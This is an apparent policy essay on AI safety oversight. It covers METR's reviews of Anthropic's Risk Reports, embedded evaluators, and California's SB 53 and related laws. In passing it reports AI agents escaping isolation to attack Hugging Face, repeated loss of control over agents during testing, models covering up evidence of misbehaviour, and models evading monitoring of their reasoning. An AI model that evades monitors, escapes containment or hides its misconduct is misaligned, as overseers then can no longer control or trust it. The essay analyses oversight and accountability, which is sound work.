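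A good score also cannot show that a company will do what it wrote. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Anthropic had the best score for risk treatment, but for eleven months, including the time of SaferAI's assessment, its biological weapons classifiers were not running on its contractors' conversations, which nobody could have learned from the policy. The Future of Life Institute found a similar mismatch at Meta, which had a reasonably good whistleblowing policy on paper but was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

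Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that publishes a lot. They reply that a framework is supposed to tell outsiders what to expect, so a company that leaves out its good practices has still failed to do part of what a framework is for. I think this is a fair point about the documents, but it does not justify ranking companies by how safe they are, and readers will be tempted to use the scores that way.

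Scoring could also make companies more cautious about what they promise. A specific commitment earns points but brings bad publicity if the company misses it or takes it back, while a vague one gets a low score once and then little attention. If critics punish a broken promise more than a missing one, lawyers will advise companies to use discretionary wording such as "may". SaferAI partly counters this by marking down such wording, and in some cases it gives full credit for independent testing in place of detailed internal rules.

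A better scorecard would list each dated or measurable promise next to what the company later did. Outsiders could already check some promises, such as publishing a model card at release or testing every six months. To check most of the important ones, such as applying a safeguard to all users, they would need someone with access to the company's records, as METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

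## METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different levels of access to internal information. Its review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, relied on a single internal document, while its review of the automated research section, published on 5 November, drew on extensive internal data.

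### Three levels of access

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around a model, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems itself, points out that a test of the final model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

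METR's own pre-release tests have similar limits. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days to run tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 through the API that customers use. It wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

| METR's work | Published in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
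|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Five tasks run on the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review | 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact it; did neither |
| Automated research review | 5 November | A private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and say whether it mattered |

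METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much these differences matter. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic published these observations when it released the model on 9 November. By then, METR was referring readers to its newer assessment of Anthropic's research, which drew on much more internal information.

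### The misalignment review

Three people wrote this review, which they call "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text, and that METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto is still a poor arrangement. The public would never learn about a blocked review, and the reviews the company allowed would look more favourable as a group than METR's work as a whole.

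METR's access was also narrower than a year earlier, when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Access has therefore depended on what Anthropic agreed to each time, and has not grown steadily.

A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and whether it omits an obvious danger. These checks are useful for Anthropic's misalignment argument, in which several claims depend on one another. But the argument also relies on monitoring to catch a misbehaving model, and reading a description of a monitor is a poor way to find out whether it works. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found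 several new vulnerabilities. Outside researchers also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026.

Preparing for a review can reveal problems too, as it did with the fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

### What METR criticised in May

METR had already reviewed the case on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used its models.

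METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Its previous research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. In addition, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's most important objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could automate it completely.

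METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders use, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that only Anthropic used.

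METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. This was a good decision, because a company that can correct its report before criticism of it is published would otherwise look more careful than it had been.

### The automated research review

For the August report, Anthropic gave METR much better evidence than a survey. According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes, the material included:

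- measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- the computing power used for training in each domain;
- benchmark scores for internal models;
- analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work;
- forecasts for a future model;
- interviews with relevant staff.

The investigation took a few months, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

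METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had said in August that its research was not yet going twice as fast. METR's two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is great.

Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the range fits both METR's view and Anthropic's, and "plausible" seems about right. The estimate also used evidence up to October, so the figure for July could have been lower.

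The estimate depended on inside access because Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. METR measured progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The recent internal models make that argument untenable, and including them raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

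The result also seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz says that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that METR just found what it expected.

### Working from what remained public

Cotra concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold, and four days later Anthropic told investors that it had.

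Cotra also worked out that if computing power for training keeps growing at its usual rate, researchers would have to improve algorithms about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour *L* and experimental computing power *C* matter equally, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to

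√(*L* × *C*).

If *C* does not change, improving algorithms *k* times as fast takes *k*² times as much labour, which gives a range of 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

The agreement between the two figures is less convincing than it seems. METR had warned in May about asking people to estimate such effects, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, the range would be about 2.8 to 5.2 before the adjustment for easy ideas. The calculation is still useful because an overall doubling sounds modest but probably requires a much larger change in how researchers work.

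### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

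According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI was behind most of the continuing acceleration. This makes the threshold much harder to judge, because it requires automation to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Outsiders can see an estimate of the pace but have to trust METR about the cause. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too, so outsiders can't tell how well METR supported its finding that nothing it had observed would stop research from accelerating further.

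Redaction removed less from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern for a report about how to do AI research faster. The redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic would have published if it had no competitors. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in exchange for getting the report, but supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

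### When the policy requires a review

Anthropic does not seem to have been required to arrange either review. Its policy requires one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands it, but Constantin reported after the August report came out that the Trust had not done so. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least demand one next time. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is past the automated research threshold.

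METR's finding shows a weakness in that second rule. An outside reviewer with extensive access thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but the rule does not require Anthropic to arrange a review as long as Anthropic disagrees, even though such a disagreement is a good reason to have one. Anthropic could fix this by also requiring a review when an evaluator finds that a model has plausibly crossed the threshold.

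Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. The policy's ban on financial interests is simple, but it is harder to write rules about friendships and shared offices.

A compulsory reviewer would have had more freedom to publish than Jurkovic and colleagues did, because the policy allows any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. But such a reviewer is mainly guaranteed a nearly complete Risk Report, while METR, in its work on automated research, examined the data behind the report in depth. The best terms would combine this freedom to publish with the access METR got in the autumn.

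The reviews also came late. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the August edition described them as of 15 July. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after that date and its research review 113 days after it. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later. If research had really doubled in speed, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months would have before. A review this late can correct the record but is unlikely to influence decisions about the models it covers.

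The yearly check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures is separate from these reviews. It is unclear whether any such check has been made public, and METR's list of publications does not include one. Publishing the results would be worthwhile because many procedural questions, such as whether a report was on time or whether the right people approved it, could be answered without revealing anything about how to build a model.

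### The October announcement

On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that, in a change from its previous way of working, it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It added that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

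Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

The new arrangement could also widen what the evaluators examine. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job of checking that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Such a team could notice a problem that Anthropic had left out of a Risk Report because the company was unaware of it. METR's research investigation was already under way before the announcement,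 so the November review is at most a partial test of the arrangement.

A good assessment requires more than access. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, on the importance of evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Redaction makes an assessment very hard to repeat, so a second team with similar access would be valuable, particularly where METR says the evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

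OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

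Every such agreement should include the ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable. The limit on using conversations is worrying because staff may know about problems that no document records. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### How independent METR is

Funding is the smallest problem for METR's independence. METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which has some value but is hard to avoid when testing them. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. This makes it more financially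 independent than an ordinary financial auditor, whose client pays for the audit.

The harshest criticism of the arrangement is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic announced the details. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

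METR called the February evidence inadequate, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold that matters most to the company's research, which suggests that it doesn't merely endorse what Anthropic says. But friendship with the people whose work is under review can affect which questions reviewers think to ask as well as how they answer them, and a reader can't detect that from a published review. It would help if METR disclosed any such ties in each review.

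The complaint about staffing has some merit. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, so having six people at one company is a large commitment, and METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. More money should allow it to hire, although AI companies also want to employ people who can do this work.

Gyges is most persuasive about METR's lack of authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while banks cannot remove their supervisors. METR also cannot stop a release or compel anyone to answer a question. It has a reason to avoid offending AI companies, because its work depends on the access they grant. Only an audit required by law could remove that reason entirely.

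Even a fully independent evaluator would depend on what the company records. An evaluator who relied on the usual alerts would have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Models could also make those records incomplete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record misbehaviour as carefully as critical security systems.

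METR's own security limits what companies will share with it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. But an organisation that holds confidential material from several leading developers will attract more determined attackers, so those developers have a legitimate reason to let evaluators examine the most sensitive data only on company equipment.

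## California's SB 53 and other rules that make frameworks binding

A developer that breaks a voluntary framework mostly risks its reputation, but since the start of 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks California law. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but largely lets them decide what to promise.

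The law was a second attempt to address these dangers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and convened a working group whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and says it takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

### Who has to comply

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

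Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's penalty section mentions only large developers, so a small company with a very capable model seems to face no fine.

California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a minimum scale of harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) and also limits how the harm can come about. The model must do one of the following:

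- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item might not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervised the model, although OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds largely concern models that help such people. Manipulation and automated research are not on the list and would count only if they led to one of the outcomes that are.

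The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss dangerous advice from its model by saying that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. On this point California is stricter than OpenAI and Google, which both let the safeguards on competitors' models affect their own decisions.

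### What the company must publish

Under SB 53, a framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, review before a model is released or used extensively inside the company, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and internal governance. The company must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Three of the twelve frameworks METR compared had no capability thresholds, but a company covered by the law must address the subject.

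By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. That rule would probably have prevented the three-week wait for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google might have argued that its experimental version was mainly for evaluating the model, which the act does not treat as deployment, but that would be hard to argue about a product open to the public.

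The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator could still obtain them long after a release.

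### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53's most important omission is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. SB 53 alone would not forbid a company from releasing models with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, as long as the company published that threshold and followed it. The act also sets no test methods, minimum safeguards or security level. A framework has to describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to hire any.

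A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days afterward. This is an improvement on 2025, when Google and xAI made parts of their frameworks vaguer without publishing a list of changes and reasons. But the public may still learn of a weaker rule only after the company has begun to use it.

This gives developers more reason to use discretionary wording such as "may". The ban on misleading statements weakens that incentive slightly. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, their management of it, or their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could still publish a vague framework, but it would take a legal risk by advertising it as strict.

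Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Fines for several violations could add up, but for Google or OpenAI they would matter much less than the publicity.

### A second set of documents

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. OpenAI says this document is both its framework under the California law and the public summary of a fuller framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice.

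The new document sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework because it adopts California's figures. Its highest cyber tier is worded almost the same as the older framework's Critical threshold, but it omits that framework's most demanding promise, to halt development at Critical. OpenAI writes that it may approve continued development of a model if the risk is acceptable, but does not write that development must otherwise stop.

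This makes it uncertain whether California could enforce the promise to halt. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, so the attorney general could argue that both are binding. OpenAI could reply that it has designated only one. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the ban on misleading statements would apply to what it says in the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 was in force during the last months of the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Whether the gap broke the law probably depends on what Anthropic had promised in the compliance framework, not in the scaling policy.

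Keeping two documents can be reasonable. A company can experiment with ambitious commitments in one without being liable for each of them, and the other can follow the law's definitions. But readers will assume the better-known document is the binding one. Each company could prevent this by stating, next to every promise in its voluntary framework, whether the company accepts a legal duty to keep it.

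### Which incidents count

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised report on incidents each year.

Most categories in the definition require serious harm to have already happened. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

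It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and although the models broke out of their isolation, exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases may have been minor, but a regulator would learn a lot from them, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. The most useful change to SB 53 would probably be to require a report whenever a model reaches an outside system without authorisation, even if nobody is harmed.

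### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other jurisdictions have adopted similar rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, with amendments, in December 2025. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, writes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

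Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with shared definitions and core obligations, to which New York adds an oversight office and Illinois an independent audit. The audit is the most important addition, because an auditor can look for broken promises that nobody has complained about.

The EU's AI Act places mandatory duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can use the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it meets those duties.

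| Rules | Main duties | Dates | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries at release; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Oversight office; up to $1 million for a first violation |
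| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar core duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Outside auditors |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Keep a framework; assess and accept or reject risks; report on each model and on serious incidents | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission; under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

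The European penalties are much more likely to influence a large company. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Agreement among the states makes compliance cheaper, since a company can use one document in several states. But the states may also share the weaknesses of California's approach, particularly that it sets no limit on risk.

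### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own rules

Before SB 53 took effect, a company could reinterpret an inconvenient threshold without legal consequences. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from August 2025. xAI published a limit of 50 percent for dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, and a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

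In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made a similar accusation against OpenAI under the new law. The complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and believed OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI called this reading wrong but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy.

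The Midas Project had a reasonable case, because a company should not decide what a safety rule means in the same document that announces a release. But the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI in court, because the state would have to show that the company broke a rule with two plausible meanings. California does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the Midas Project made further allegations, saying that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra did not assign any of the risk tiers from the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

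The complaint is weakest on manipulation, for which the document has no tiers, and on cybersecurity, where Astra's Critical rating gives much the same information as a tier would. OpenAI also promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and did not clearly promise to publish them.

It is much stronger on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, while the newer document has three tiers for it. The second tier includes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when its written reasoning is monitored. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra had some of this ability, so readers had good reason to ask which tier Astra was in. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a company carries out under its framework. If OpenAI assessed this risk, it should have summarised the result under a recognisable heading, and if it did not assess the risk, it may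 have failed to follow its framework.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

California's first big case came from the Hugging Face attack rather than from these complaints. In August state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm, and said they intended to take decisive action. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November.

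The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and violated its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

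Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, a company can keep even a state with subpoena power from learning much for months. By contrast, METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools.

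The caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, probably in part because SB 53 provides only for fines and Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change what it does. Four nonprofits made a similar choice that month when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, and only the attorney general could have sued for a penalty under SB 53. Older, more general laws have therefore been at least as important as SB 53 in its first year.

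### Trust without much verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a group led by Scott Singer, examines how California should implement SB 53 and defends the law's basic design. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check what the companies say.

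The report says California has to decide early which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. It also says the state will need better capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The group had a lot of relevant experience, but one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

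The argument for gathering evidence first is sensible, but the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) made this objection before the law took effect, and predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support this prediction. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading system cards, and OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim.

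### Staff as a source of evidence

When a developer breaks a promise and public documents don't show it, its staff may be the only people who know. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Anthropic already does, and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

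However, SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An engineer who comes across a problem in another team's work may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention contractors, some of whom might have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were off. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

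Some staff have voiced their concerns publicly when resigning. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

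Giving up a well-paid job in protest suggests sincerity, and Robinson was unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's reports with the evidence behind them. But nobody can check a general judgement about culture. A specific statement, such as that a report left out a particular test result, would be much more useful to an investigator, though confidentiality agreements may make it risky to say so publicly. A confidential report to the attorney general avoids some of that risk. People who resign in protest may weaken this source of evidence, because the definition doesn't mention former employees and they can't report what happens after they leave.

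### Proposals for compulsory testing

At the federal level, companies have mainly made voluntary pledges, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord includes a promise of outside evaluation, but a company can keep that promise without learning or revealing much if it chooses its own evaluator and the terms of access.

California is moving towards compulsory checks. The governor's office recommends in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent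 organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Together these proposals would change the basis of SB 53, because companies would no longer set all their own rules. Testing during development would also cover the stage when the Hugging Face attack happened. OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen the law. In August it called for better cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

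Legislators have begun to turn such ideas into bills. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an updated draft of the federal FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. In California, lawmakers introduced two bills on 7 December, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both in *RTFB*. AB 1 would build on SB 53 and, in his view, bring it closer to what it should have been from the start. The far more aggressive SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in research. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want to station independent auditors inside the leading companies.

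The main practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to do much of this testing. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, says the most important requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and a supply of certified assessors that do not exist yet. It expects them to take several years to develop. This is a serious problem for any law that makes a release depend on a single test result, as the ambiguous biology trials suggest.

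That objection is much weaker against checking whether companies have kept their promises, which mostly requires access to their records and systems. Illinois's first audits could start with those checks, but they aren't due until 2028. California could find out sooner by giving its own registered auditors that access.
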